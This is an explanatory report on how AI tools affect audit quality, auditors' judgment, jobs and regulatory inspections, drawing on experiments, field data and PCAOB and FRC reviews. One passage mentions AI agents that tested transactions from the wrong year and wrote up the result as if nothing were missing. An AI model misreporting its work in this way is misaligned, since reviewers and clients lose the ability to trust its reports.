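Auditors are often reluctant to raise problems with their colleagues, especially when they work remotely. *You've Got a Chatbot Friend in Me* reports an experiment in which auditors were more likely to speak up about an issue that needed follow-up when they used a generative AI chatbot. The increase was larger among remote workers. When the issue did not affect the audit, the chatbot made them less likely to raise it. This is better than a general increase in caution, which would also have sent managers more trivial questions.

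### When reviewers accept too much

Regulators worry more about auditors trusting automated tools too much than too little. Peters (2022), in *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, found that auditors were less skeptical of work done by automated tools than of the same work done by a member of their team. This lower skepticism did not measurably carry over to their next task. Generative AI might have a wider effect, because it takes over more of the work. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, proposed two experiments to test whether handing a task to generative AI reduces auditors' motivation and makes their judgment worse afterwards.

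Auditors may also question a tool less because someone else designed it. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) describes an experiment in which 173 audit practitioners looked at a data test. The test, which was not AI, compared a company's sales with its other figures and with industry trends. Most of the data agreed, but one part did not, which raised the possibility of fraud. Of the participants told to imagine they had helped develop the test, 54% said more work was needed and took the matter to their boss or the client's management, compared with 26% of those who had inherited the test from someone else.

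This matters for AI because central teams build the firms' platforms, so almost every auditor who uses one has inherited it rather than helped design it. The researchers attribute the drop to a weaker sense of ownership, and a firm can hardly involve tens of thousands of people in designing each tool.

The experiment also included a simple remedy, a memo explaining how the test had been developed. Among participants who received it, 34% followed up the warning. If the three groups were equal in size, that is only about five more people than without the memo, so the benefit is uncertain. Even if the memo caused the whole increase, it reversed less than a third of the drop in follow-up.

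In these two experiments the tool's work was sound or its warning was real, so they didn't test whether people catch AI's mistakes. Researchers have to plant mistakes to test that. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale, though with managers in finance and human resources instead of auditors. Each of the 1,261 managers received five documents to review and sign off, such as budgets for the finance managers, and every document contained errors. Some managers read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool, while others read that an "AI employee" or a human employee had.

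Across the whole sample, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. But among the 23% of managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on their organizational charts, those who thought the drafts came from an AI employee caught 16% fewer errors than those who thought they came from a tool. They also assigned less responsibility for the work to themselves and more to the AI. This result is tentative because it comes from a preliminary draft and concerns only about 290 people, divided among three labels. Audit firms that describe their agents as "digital teammates" should probably still consider it.

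In the draft's figures, the 16% drop was 7 percentage points, which implies that managers in that group caught only about 44% of the errors when they believed they were checking a tool's work. These managers were experienced, and their only task was to review five documents.

The "AI employee" label also made these managers 22 percentage points more likely to ask for additional review. A second review could more than compensate for weaker checking. If two reviewers each independently caught 37% of the errors, together they would find 60% (1 − 0.63²), more than one reviewer who catches 44%. But a second review doubles the work, and a reviewer who knows someone has already looked may search less carefully.

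Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which teachers also missed errors in grades that the researchers had labeled as AI-generated. Assessing students' work is a core part of a teacher's expertise, so professional experience did not reliably prevent these mistakes.

Reviewers' beliefs about a tool's accuracy may matter more than the tool's name. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with AI systems as the reviewers, so its results are only suggestive about people. The reviewers checked drafts, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When they knew the true rate, all 40 reviews looked something up and no wrong figure reached the client. When the instructions put the rate at 3%, 29 of the 40 looked nothing up, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Every reviewer that looked up a line exposing the error corrected it, so all the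 failures came from not checking.

Telling auditors that a tool is 97% accurate might cause the same problem if the figure comes from clean test data and the client's records are messy. Explaining individual outputs is not a simple solution either. In research outside auditing, explanations have on average added little to the benefit of the AI's advice itself, and a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

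### Why a pair can do worse than its better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, as MIT Sloan reports, to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. This gap is fairly small, but many people would expect the combination to do better.

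In a hypothetical example, a tool predicts whether each of 100 borrowers will repay and is right about 90, while an auditor working alone would be right about 80. The auditor sees the tool's predictions and overrules 15 of them, of which 4 were wrong and 11 were right. Together they get 90 + 4 − 11 = 83 right, which is better than the auditor alone but worse than the tool alone.

An auditor using the tool outperforms the tool alone only if the auditor corrects more predictions than they spoil. An auditor who overruled 5 predictions and was right about 4 of them would raise the number of correct predictions from 90 to 93. The auditor needs to recognize which of the tool's predictions are wrong, which is a different skill from predicting loan defaults well.

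Excessive trust can also make the pair worse than its better member. If the auditor would be right about 90 borrowers and the tool about 80, an auditor who always deferred to the tool would bring the pair down to 80. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI tended to gain when the people were better at the task, and to lose when the AI was better. A person who is good at a task is presumably also better at judging when to ignore bad advice. Combinations also showed losses on decisions and did significantly better at creating content, which suggests that AI may help an auditor more with drafting a memo than with deciding whether to accept an estimate.

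On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, so these results are not a reason for auditors to work without it. Since the law requires a person to sign the opinion, firms are often choosing between an auditor with AI and an auditor without it. The comparison with AI alone is more relevant to narrower decisions, such as whether a person should be able to overrule the software that matches invoices. Vaccaro and colleagues covered only experiments published up to mid-2023. Current AI is much stronger, so by the pattern they found, an ordinary reviewer may now lower its performance on more tasks.

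Later research on medical diagnosis found a better way to combine people and AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that included both doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models made different mistakes. The researchers combined separate diagnoses, so no doctor had to decide whether to trust the AI.

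An audit team can't settle every question by a vote, but it would preserve the same independence by comparing an auditor's own list of risks with the AI's, as described earlier.

### How auditors can both distrust and over-trust AI

The findings of Commerford and colleagues and of Peters can both hold because the experiments used different human comparisons. Commerford and colleagues compared AI with the audit firm's valuation specialists, who know more about property values than most auditors do. Peters compared automated tools with an ordinary member of the audit team. An auditor who trusts a specialist most, software somewhat less and a junior colleague least would show algorithm aversion in the Commerford experiment and automation bias in the Peters experiment.

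The auditors also faced different decisions. At Heartland, the AI's evidence contradicted the client's figures, and acting on it would have meant an awkward conversation with managers who did not want to change them. By contrast, accepting work that a tool has finished saves effort and upsets nobody. In both situations, the easier choice is to leave the client's accounts alone. Convenience can't fully explain the Heartland result, because the auditors gave more weight to specialists' evidence that was equally unwelcome. But when the evidence came from a machine, they may have used that as an excuse to make the easier choice.

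If this is right, a firm can't solve the problem by encouraging staff to trust AI more or to trust it less. More trust would help when a tool raises an unwelcome objection, but would hurt when it wrongly reports that everything agrees. Experts may be especially prone to dismissing such objections. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes in its review of earlier research that algorithm aversion is often stronger among specialists, and that unreflective trust in algorithms can lead people to ignore what they know about the situation.

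To tell whether auditors rely on a tool too much or too little, we need to know how often it is right. An auditor who ignores half of a tool's warnings may be careless, or may have learned that half of them are false alarms.

### What jurors punish

Auditors also have to consider how their use of AI would look in court. In the United States, juries can decide whether an auditor was negligent, so researchers give people a summary of an invented case and ask for a verdict. Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) studied audits in which software had flagged many unusual items. Mock jurors considered the auditors more negligent if AI had chosen which of these items to follow up than if members of the audit team had. *The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity* likewise reports that mock jurors were more likely to find negligence when AI had done the audit work.

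Jurors sometimes judge auditors less harshly for using technology. Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Carlson (2023), in *Do Audit Data Analytics Influence Juror Perceptions of Audit Quality*, summarize an experiment in which auditors had given a clean opinion on the client's controls. Jurors considered the auditors more negligent if they had tested a traditional sample than if they had used advanced data analysis. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts* describes two experiments in which an apparent conflict of interest had less influence on jurors' judgments of the firm's liability when AI had performed the procedures. Jurors may reason that friendship with the client can't bias software.

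One possible explanation for most of these results is that jurors like auditors to use software to examine more evidence, but dislike auditors letting it make decisions. That would encourage firms to use AI widely for analysis and have a named person choose what to investigate. It could also encourage them to have someone formally approve a choice that the software actually made.

Medical experiments have compared following AI's advice with overruling it, which the experiments with auditors did not do. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* reports that mock jurors viewed doctors who followed AI's advice favorably, even if the advice was wrong and harmed the patient. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) describes an experiment in which potential jurors were more likely to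 blame a radiologist for missing an abnormality if an AI system had caught it than if the system had missed it too.

If jurors treat auditors in the same way, auditors are safest agreeing with the tool. Suppose the software flags one of the wholesaler's December sales, and the auditor accepts the sales director's explanation. If the sale turns out to be forged, the firm's files will contain the warning that the auditor dismissed. If the software had cleared the forged sale and the auditor had done nothing, the auditor could point out that the tool missed it too.

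This incentive would counteract the aversion in the Heartland case, because auditors would take warnings more seriously. But it would also discourage them from clearing false alarms quickly, and would do little to make them look for what the tool missed. Jury experiments only approximate real litigation, in which expert witnesses argue about professional standards for days and most cases settle before a verdict. Still, many auditors are cautious about litigation, so even a small risk could affect how they document their use of AI.

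### Which ways of reviewing have support

Reviewers can reduce over-reliance on AI by forming their own view before they see its answer. The best-known evidence comes from outside auditing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people make decisions about the nutritional content of meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to answer first, wait for the AI's recommendation or click to request it. They accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who simply received the AI's answer with an explanation, but they still accepted some and liked these arrangements less. If an audit firm made independent judgment optional, busy staff would probably skip it.

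Arguing against the conclusion can also help. In Peters' experiment, automation weakened auditors' skepticism less when they were put in a "counterarguing" mindset. A firm could build this into a review by asking reviewers for the strongest reason a working paper might be wrong. After many papers, though, reviewers may start pasting in the same reason each time.

Reviewers also seem to benefit from having done the work themselves. Carrasco (2016) found that junior auditors who had prepared basic audit tasks before reviewing working papers caught more planted mechanical errors than those who had only reviewed. The study did not involve AI, but firms are now moving juniors from preparing papers to reviewing them. A firm could have each reviewer prepare a few papers by hand before checking an AI agent's versions of the rest.

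All of this evidence comes from short exercises. Participants in the Heartland experiment read a description of the AI system but never used it. They made one decision about a client they would never meet, with no deadline and no manager to overrule them. In a real audit, a senior's proposed adjustment goes to a manager and a partner, who might restore the missing $8.6 million or negotiate the adjustment down further. Auditors also use the same tool for months. Their distrust may fade if they learn how often it is right, or a long run of correct results may make them careless, and an hour-long case can't show which will happen.

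The planted-error tests suggested earlier would give firms better evidence about their own reviewers, and *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a useful model from another field. In that experiment, machine-learning researchers had an hour to find mistakes in a paper that an AI agent had written. The experimenters discarded the obvious planted errors, leaving 36, and gave everyone the same faulty paper and code. Some reviewers also received reports from AI auditors, so comparing the two groups can show how much the reports add to what people find alone.

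*Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can overstate how well reviewers detect real ones, presumably because clumsy insertions are easier to notice. An audit firm could avoid this by reusing mistakes its AI agents have made, such as testing transactions from the wrong year and writing up the result as if nothing were missing. It would also need to keep planted errors rare, since reviewers who expect one in every working paper will look harder than they normally do, and to keep a secure list of them so that someone could remove them all before the partner signed.

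## What data from accounting and audit firms show

Researchers have studied records from accounting firms to see how AI changes audits over several years. Outsiders rarely know which audits involved AI, so researchers have had to infer it from firms' hiring, their clients' annual reports or surveys of accountants. The two largest studies cover 2010 to 2019, when audit firms used machine learning but not generative AI. Their results therefore apply to older tools, but anyone who studies today's tools will face the same methodological problems.

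### Counting AI workers in résumés

Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, used more than 310,000 résumés to estimate how much the 36 largest US audit firms had invested in AI. They used job advertisements to find the terms that best identify AI jobs, such as "machine learning" and "neural networks", then calculated the share of each firm's employees whose résumés included those terms. They also interviewed 17 partners from the eight largest firms, who said they used AI mainly to improve quality, for example by detecting anomalies and assessing risk.

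The main test was whether firms that had invested more in AI staff over three years then did better audits. An increase in this investment of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the firms varied, went with a 5.0% lower likelihood that a client would restate its accounts. The same increase went with audit fees that were 0.9% lower after one year and 2.1% lower after three. It also went with 3.6% fewer accounting employees after three years and 7.1% fewer after four. The drop came from junior staff, whose numbers were 11.8% lower after four years, while the researchers found no significant change among managers and partners.

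Some further checks support a link between the fall in restatements and AI in particular. Hiring software engineers and data analysts did not explain the fall. The link was stronger from 2014 to 2017 than from 2010 to 2013, as one would expect if firms were using AI more. It was also stronger among retailers, which many of the partners considered the most suitable clients for AI tools. But it became much weaker when the researchers counted AI workers in each office instead of each firm. They attribute this to firms having a few central teams build AI tools for everyone.

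### Offices that hired AI workers

Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, used the same kind of keywords but reached the opposite conclusion about jobs. They analyzed 407,000 résumés from 648 US offices of 163 audit firms, and counted an office as using AI from the year it first hired an AI worker.

They then compared the change in the number of auditors at those offices with the change at offices that had not yet hired an AI worker. For example, if an office of 100 auditors grew to 110 after its first AI hire, while a similar office without one grew to 105, this method would attribute the five extra auditors to AI. On average, offices that hired AI workers ended up with 4.3% more auditors, or about three more people in an average office of 77. The increase was 4.7% among junior auditors and 3.3% among mid-level auditors, with no significant change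 among senior auditors.

Law and Shen also examined 34,839 job advertisements. After an office hired an AI worker, its advertisements for the same auditor job were 3.6% more likely to ask for cognitive skills such as problem solving, but no more likely to ask for machine-learning skills. The change is small, but it is consistent with auditors spending more time interpreting what the tools found.

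None of the 11 audit partners interviewed said that AI had replaced auditors, and several said their firms had hired more people as business grew. The partners spoke anonymously, but they may still prefer this account because they need to recruit graduates every year.

### Why the two studies disagree about jobs

The studies differ on fees and restatements as well as jobs:

| | Fedyk and colleagues | Law and Shen |
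|---|---|---|
| What they compared | Firms with more or less investment in AI staff | Offices with and without an AI worker |
| Staff | 7.1% fewer accounting employees after four years | 4.3% more auditors |
| Audit fees | 0.9% lower after one year | No significant change |
| All restatements | Less likely | No significant change |
| Serious restatements | Less likely | Less likely |

The disagreement about jobs is partly about how to interpret the data. Law and Shen point out that Fedyk and colleagues measured the growth rate of the workforce, and a firm whose staff grows by 2% instead of 5% is still adding people.

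Both results could also be right, because one study compares firms and the other compares offices. Imagine a firm with two offices of 100 auditors, each of which would have grown to 110 without AI. The firm buys AI tools for both but hires an AI specialist in only one, which grows to 108 while the other grows to 104. The firm now has 212 auditors instead of 220, so comparing it with rival firms would suggest that AI reduced jobs, while comparing its two offices would suggest that AI created jobs.

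The example also shows a weakness in comparing offices. If central teams build the tools, an office can use AI without employing any AI workers, so Law and Shen may have compared offices that used AI with others that also used it. The partners they interviewed said local offices decide how to use the centrally built tools, which partly answers this objection. Even so, Law and Shen could not determine which technology each audit team had used.

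Both job estimates are fragile. When Law and Shen repeated the earlier analysis, they found that its result may depend on adjusting for both firm size and Big Four membership. These two factors overlap heavily, which can make a weak result look statistically significant.

Their own result has a similar problem, because a growing office might hire auditors and AI workers at the same time without either causing the other. To address this, they used the share of each state's workforce with an IT degree, which should make an office more likely to hire AI workers but not otherwise affect how many auditors it needs. This method implies that hiring an AI worker more than doubles the number of auditors in an office, which is hard to believe when the main estimate is 4.3%. States with a growing supply of IT graduates may also have had fast-growing companies that needed audits. Law and Shen warn readers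 not to treat their evidence as causal, and that advice seems right for both studies.

### Serious corrections fell, but minor ones may not have

Law and Shen found that clients of offices with AI workers were less likely to make the most serious kind of restatement, in which a company tells investors not to rely on its earlier accounts. Each year, these restatements normally affected 3.4% of the client accounts in the study, and the rate was 1.2 percentage points lower for offices with AI workers. Restatements did not fall overall, and minor ones appeared to rise by slightly more than serious ones fell, although that increase was not statistically significant.

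The estimate for restatements involving the SEC shows how uncertain these numbers are. Such cases affected 0.8% of accounts, and the estimated reduction was 1.0 percentage point. Law and Shen describe this as an improvement of about 125%, but a rate can't fall by more than 100%. AI may have reduced these cases, but there were too few to estimate by how much.

Fedyk and colleagues report a 5.0% reduction for all restatements and a 0.3% reduction for those involving an SEC investigation, but their summary doesn't specify whether these are percentage points. If the second figure meant 0.3% of Law and Shen's 0.8% rate, it would be about one fewer case per 40,000 annual audits, too few to detect in data of this size. The figures are therefore probably percentage points. If so, an overall restatement rate like the 14% in Law and Shen's data would fall to about 9%. That is a surprisingly large effect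 for AI workers, who made up about 0.2% of the staff in the firms Fedyk and colleagues studied.

Law and Shen also tested the auditors' opinions more directly. Auditors must warn readers if they have substantial doubt that a company will survive the next year. The researchers counted an error if a company got this warning but did not go bankrupt within 12 months, or went bankrupt without a warning. Offices with AI workers made about a third fewer errors, entirely because they issued fewer unnecessary warnings. They missed as many bankruptcies as before, but the data included only about 50 of these, so the study could have failed to detect a moderate change in either direction.

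Some of those "unnecessary" warnings may have been correct. A company with a 40% chance of failure deserves a warning, even though it will probably survive. Auditors could also reduce this kind of error by issuing fewer warnings, without understanding their clients any better.

In another test, Law and Shen predicted which clients were most likely to have weak controls, and counted an error if one of the riskiest 1% received a clean opinion on its controls. Offices with AI workers made fewer of these errors too. But the test relied on a statistical prediction, so it would count an auditor as wrong for correctly finding that one of these clients had sound controls.

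### Why few restatements can mean good or bad audits

A company restates its accounts only after somebody discovers an error, so a low number of restatements can mean that auditors caught the errors before publication or that nobody has found them yet.

For example, 100 of an audit firm's 1,000 clients might publish accounts with a serious error. If half of the errors later come to light, there will be 50 restatements. The firm then adopts an AI tool, and restatements fall to 40. The tool may have caught 20 errors before publication, leaving 80, half of which came to light. But there could still be 100 errors, of which only 40 came to light. This could happen if the firm used the same tool again the next year and it missed the same error, which a new team of people might have noticed.

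A better tool can also increase restatements at first. If it finds mistakes in last year's figures that the previous team missed, more companies will correct their accounts. Law and Shen reduce this problem by assigning each restatement to the year of the faulty accounts instead of the year of the correction, so an old error that a new tool uncovers counts against the old audit.

Restatements are still worth studying because research cited by Law and Shen found that they best predict the audit violations regulators identify most often. But errors can take years to emerge, so Law and Shen ended their restatement analysis in 2017 even though they had staff data up to 2019. On the same schedule, researchers could not judge audits of 2026 accounts until about 2029. Regulators' inspections can provide an earlier measure because they don't depend on someone finding an error in the accounts.

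### Better firms may adopt AI first

Even a perfect measure of audit quality would not show that AI caused an improvement, because firms choose whether to adopt it, which creates selection bias. Law and Shen found that Big Four offices were 12.2% more likely to hire AI workers than other offices. Offices also hired AI workers earlier if they earned higher fees, lost fewer staff, or were in counties with younger and better-educated populations. An office with plenty of money and experienced staff would probably do good audits without AI.

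Comparing each office with its own past controls for lasting differences between offices, such as a long tradition of careful work, but not for other changes made at the same time as the AI hiring. A new head of audit might buy AI tools, drop the riskiest clients and give teams another week for each audit. Restatements would then fall, and the drop would look like an effect of AI. The partners Law and Shen interviewed said that AI had not changed how they chose clients. That makes a change in clients a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out others, such as extra time for each audit.

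Selection could also make AI look less effective than it is. A firm may invest in AI to improve its audits after several recent restatements. If it starts with worse clients or weaker teams than its rivals, its results could remain below average even if the tools help.

### When the client uses AI

Audited companies may use AI too. Fedyk and colleagues found that the fall in restatements came entirely from auditors' investment in AI, not from their clients'. Park, Wu and colleagues, in *Client AI Adoption and Auditing*, suggest that it matters what the client uses AI for. They measured AI adoption using the text of US public companies' annual reports from 2010 to 2022, and distinguished AI used in internal processes from AI in the products and services the companies sell.

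When clients used AI in their internal processes, audit fees fell and financial reporting became more disciplined. If the wholesaler in the earlier example used AI to match its invoices with deliveries, its auditors might receive tidier records and need less time to test them. Park and colleagues found that companies with AI in their products, by contrast, became more likely to issue restatements, but not more likely to make material misstatements. A company that starts selling an AI service may have to decide how to record revenue from subscriptions, usage charges and free trials, which gives its auditors more to examine. When the researchers did not separate the two uses, they found no systematic change in fees, probably because savings on some audits offset extra work on others.

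They interpret the additional restatements as a sign that auditors were watching these clients more closely and finding more errors. This is plausible, but the companies may also have made more small mistakes because their accounts had become more complicated. Either would produce more restatements without more material misstatements. To distinguish between them, researchers would need to know how many errors the auditors found and corrected before publication, which firms seldom reveal.

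Annual reports are also an imperfect guide to what a company does with AI. Executives may mention AI to impress investors, and some suppliers have exaggerated how much of their work AI does. Law and Shen mention ScaleFactor, which claimed to automate small businesses' bookkeeping with AI. Forbes reported that it had hired accountants to complete customers' books by hand. A researcher who relied on ScaleFactor's marketing would have counted those accountants' work as evidence of successful automation.

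### Generative AI in bookkeeping

The most detailed field data on generative AI come from accountants who keep companies' books. In *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, Murray (2025) describes how Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analyzed transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. The firms used AI software that categorizes transactions, among other tasks. Murray notes that the accountants used AI mainly for bookkeeping and that more complex areas such as auditing were "largely untouched".

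Bookkeepers prepare the records that auditors later examine. If AI puts a repair bill in the wrong category, a bookkeeper, manager or auditor may still correct it before publication. An auditor who accepts the wrong category may be the last person to check it. The study can therefore show how professionals work with generative AI, but not whether audits improve.

*Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) reports surveys from November 2024 and March 2025 in which accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who did not. Extensive users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about 3.5 hours in a 40-hour week, and more time communicating with clients and checking quality. PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* reports that AI users also logged 21% more billable hours.

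These figures don't fit together well if AI is the only explanation. An accountant who saves 8.5% of the week and spends all of it on similar clients can serve about 9% more clients (1 ÷ 0.915 ≈ 1.09). The accountants in the study apparently spent some of the saved time on existing clients, which would leave less for new ones. AI may also have sped up other tasks, but accountants with many clients, or with small and simple ones, were probably keener to adopt it. Almost all of the surveyed accountants already used the software made by the company that worked with the researchers, so they may not represent accountants in general.

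Accountants who used AI also closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, about two weeks after the end of the month instead of about three. Their ledgers were also more detailed, with 12% more accounts for categorizing transactions. For example, a company might list bonuses and benefits separately instead of recording everything paid to staff as payroll.

The researchers treat speed and detail as signs of better reporting. Both are useful to a manager who wants to know in mid-March how much the company spent on bonuses in February, but neither measures accuracy. Software that wrongly recorded bonuses as benefits would produce an equally detailed ledger just as quickly.

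A pilot experiment tested accuracy more directly. Participants randomly assigned AI help categorized transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. Choi and Xie's *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), the public registration of their research, gives random assignment as one reason for running the experiment, since the firms in the field data had chosen to use AI. Choi and Xie planned to have 50 accountants work with AI and 50 without it. The pilot is good evidence that AI helps categorize transactions, but that is among the simplest tasks accountants do.

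### Who questions an uncertain answer

The software in the study gave each suggestion a confidence score. A payment to a hardware store might get a low score because it could be a repair, a tool or stock for resale. The score is supposed to draw the accountant's attention to such cases, much as the FRC's hypothetical contract tool refers uncertain contracts to an auditor.

According to Murray, senior accountants stepped in when the AI system's confidence dropped, whereas junior ones were more likely to accept its output even when it was flagged as uncertain. Choi and Xie, quoted in CFO Dive, add that less experienced accountants sometimes used the AI's suggestions too little. Both mistakes meant that juniors gained less from the software.

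Experienced accountants were also more selective about which tasks they gave to AI. They used it more than less experienced accountants did for categorizing transactions, but less for accruals, which record income or costs in the period they belong to, before any money changes hands. For example, an accountant may have to estimate an electricity bill that won't arrive until next month and can't find the amount in bank records.

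Seniority did not entirely prevent overreliance on AI. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports the researchers' finding that accountants in general tended to follow the AI's suggestions even when it proposed diverging categories for an uncertain transaction. In the survey, 62% of accountants said they worried about errors in AI-generated reporting, so many who knew the risk may still have accepted doubtful suggestions.

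A confidence score therefore helps most if the uncertain cases go to someone able to resolve them. A firm could send low-confidence items to a senior accountant and let juniors handle the rest. But it would need a steady supply of senior accountants, and most of them start as juniors. If audit firms respond to AI by hiring fewer juniors, as Fedyk and colleagues found for the older technology, they may have fewer people who can do this work in ten years. Those who remain may also lose skills they no longer practice.

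### Early evidence on generative AI inside audit firms

The tools auditors used from 2010 to 2019 mostly helped them find things to examine, while the agents that Huang and colleagues tested in 2026 could complete whole working papers. The older results on staff and restatements may therefore be a poor guide to future effects. Studies from 2026 are closer to current practice, but they rely largely on people's opinions.

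The University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing* (2026) describes Jette Fabian and Nicole Ratzinger-Sakel's survey of experienced auditors at a German Big Four firm. They studied whether auditors perceive better quality and efficiency with AI designed solely for auditing the management report, in which a company's directors describe its business and prospects. Auditors can judge well whether a tool saves them time, but they can't report errors that both they and the tool missed.

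Half of the finance leaders surveyed by the Financial Education and Research Foundation said AI had improved the quality of their latest audit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026). The survey covered audits of 2024 accounts, before the largest firms introduced most of their AI agents. Finance leaders also have a conflict of interest in judging audit quality, because the auditors are checking their work. They may prefer an audit with fewer questions than shareholders might want.

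KPMG's trial of a full AI audit could have produced better evidence because agents and people examined the same company's accounts in the same year, so AI users couldn't have had easier clients. If KPMG published the misstatements that agents and people each found in this trial and the 20 it plans to run, outsiders could count how many each missed. But Umesh reports that the company in the first trial remains unnamed, so researchers can't check whether it later restates its accounts.

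Firms could also test AI while introducing it. A firm that can't train everyone at once could randomly choose which offices get a new tool first, then compare their audits with those of the offices still waiting. The waiting offices would be a fair comparison group, which neither Fedyk and colleagues nor Law and Shen had.

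## What regulators' inspections show

Restatements can take years to appear, but the PCAOB carries out most of its inspections within seven months of the auditor's report. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 20% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2024 and 8% of those they examined in 2025. EY credits its own improvement partly to technology, while a critic of the regulator suspects that inspections have become more lenient.

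### How an inspection works

The PCAOB annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Jha (2026) reports in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* that PCAOB staff examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms in 2025.

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) describes how inspectors picked 64 of EY's audits. They chose 48 mainly for their apparent risk and 12 at random. A special team chose the other four to study particular topics, such as work that EY had sent to offshore service centers. Because inspectors favor riskier audits, the share they find deficient isn't an estimate for all of a firm's audits.

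Inspectors then read the working papers for part of each audit, usually a complicated area such as revenue, and interview the team. If they still see a problem after discussing it with the firm, they describe it in writing and the firm can reply. The most serious findings go into Part I.A of the inspection report, which covers audits where the firm signed its opinion without enough suitable evidence. The published deficiency rates are based on these findings.

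In one of EY's three deficient audits, a technology company hadn't recorded certain taxes on its foreign profits, saying it planned to keep the money invested abroad. EY's team checked those plans only by asking managers about them. In another, the team relied on schedules that an insurance client had prepared, without testing their accuracy. The AI agents that Huang and colleagues tested made a similar mistake when they relied on a client's list over a bank statement.

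The technology company's plans may have been genuine and its tax figure correct. Inspectors usually can't tell, because they work from the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures, without direct access to its managers or books. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the audit profession's view, only one of the 312 audits by the six largest firms reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement. Inspections are therefore better at showing whether the file supports the opinion than whether the opinion was right.

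Inspections provide limited evidence about AI because a tool might improve the audit file without improving the audit. EY uses some of its newer AI to review the quality and consistency of audit documentation, according to CFO Dive. If the tool reminds auditors to write down a test they have already done, they may avoid an inspection deficiency without catching any more errors.

### What six UK firms measured

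The FRC's *Thematic Review* (June 2025) examined how BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC approve and monitor automated tools and techniques, meaning technology used to assess audit risks or obtain audit evidence. The FRC studied the firms' procedures and a small sample of tools. It did not test whether the tools improved audits, and none of the firms had formally measured this.

The firms mainly counted how many audit teams used their more popular tools, and they typically did this to manage software licenses. One firm reported usage against targets for certain key tools, but a firm could meet such a target even if the tool made its audits worse.

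All six firms tested whether a tool worked as intended before releasing it, for example by comparing its output with the expected result. Only two explicitly recorded a tool's limits when approving it. The others said they told users about limits through training and guidance where relevant. However, firms typically gave formal training only on global tools that they expected many teams to use, so an auditor using a specialized tool might have to learn about its limits from a guidance note.

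Some older tools had never gone through the formal approval process, although the firms said they had tested them when they introduced them. Most firms retested a tool only when it changed, and usually relied on the person responsible for it to notice when a change required retesting. One firm required tools to be reapproved at least every three years.

The firms couldn't tell which tools improved audits and which merely had many users, and the FRC encouraged them to develop ways to measure the difference. These findings don't show that the tools were unreliable.

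The firms answered in the second quarter of 2024, so their practices may have changed. At the time, they used machine learning to find unusual journal entries and sales, but used generative AI only to assist staff, for instance through chatbots. They were still planning how to adapt their approval processes to AI.

The FRC reported in 2017 that data analytics had the potential to improve audit quality, and in 2025 it was still describing the "significant potential" of automated tools. Its list of published reviews, *Audit Thematic Reviews*, includes none on audit tools after June 2025. Its 2026 guidance advises firms on testing AI but does not measure AI's effect on audits.

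### Large falls in US deficiencies

The PCAOB published its 2025 inspection results for the six largest US firms in August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these shares of inspected audits with Part I.A deficiencies:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
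| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The years refer to when the inspections took place, and the inspections mostly cover the previous year's accounts. The Big Four's combined rate was also 26% in 2022, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026).

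The Big Four had 50 deficient audits out of 255 in 2024 and 20 out of 256 in 2025. EY accounts for half of that drop, falling from 18 deficient audits to 3. The combined deficiency rate at the other three firms fell from about 17% to 9%.

According to the blog post, a combined fall this large would occur roughly once in 14,000 times if the underlying rate had stayed the same. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the calculation doesn't show what changed.

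Rates also changed sharply before firms had generative AI. EY's rose from 21% in 2021 to 46% in 2022 (Brasseur, 2024). PwC's was 3.6% in 2021, and Deloitte's was 4% in 2020. A rate of 5% is therefore not suspicious by itself, though EY's fall from 28% in a single year is unusual.

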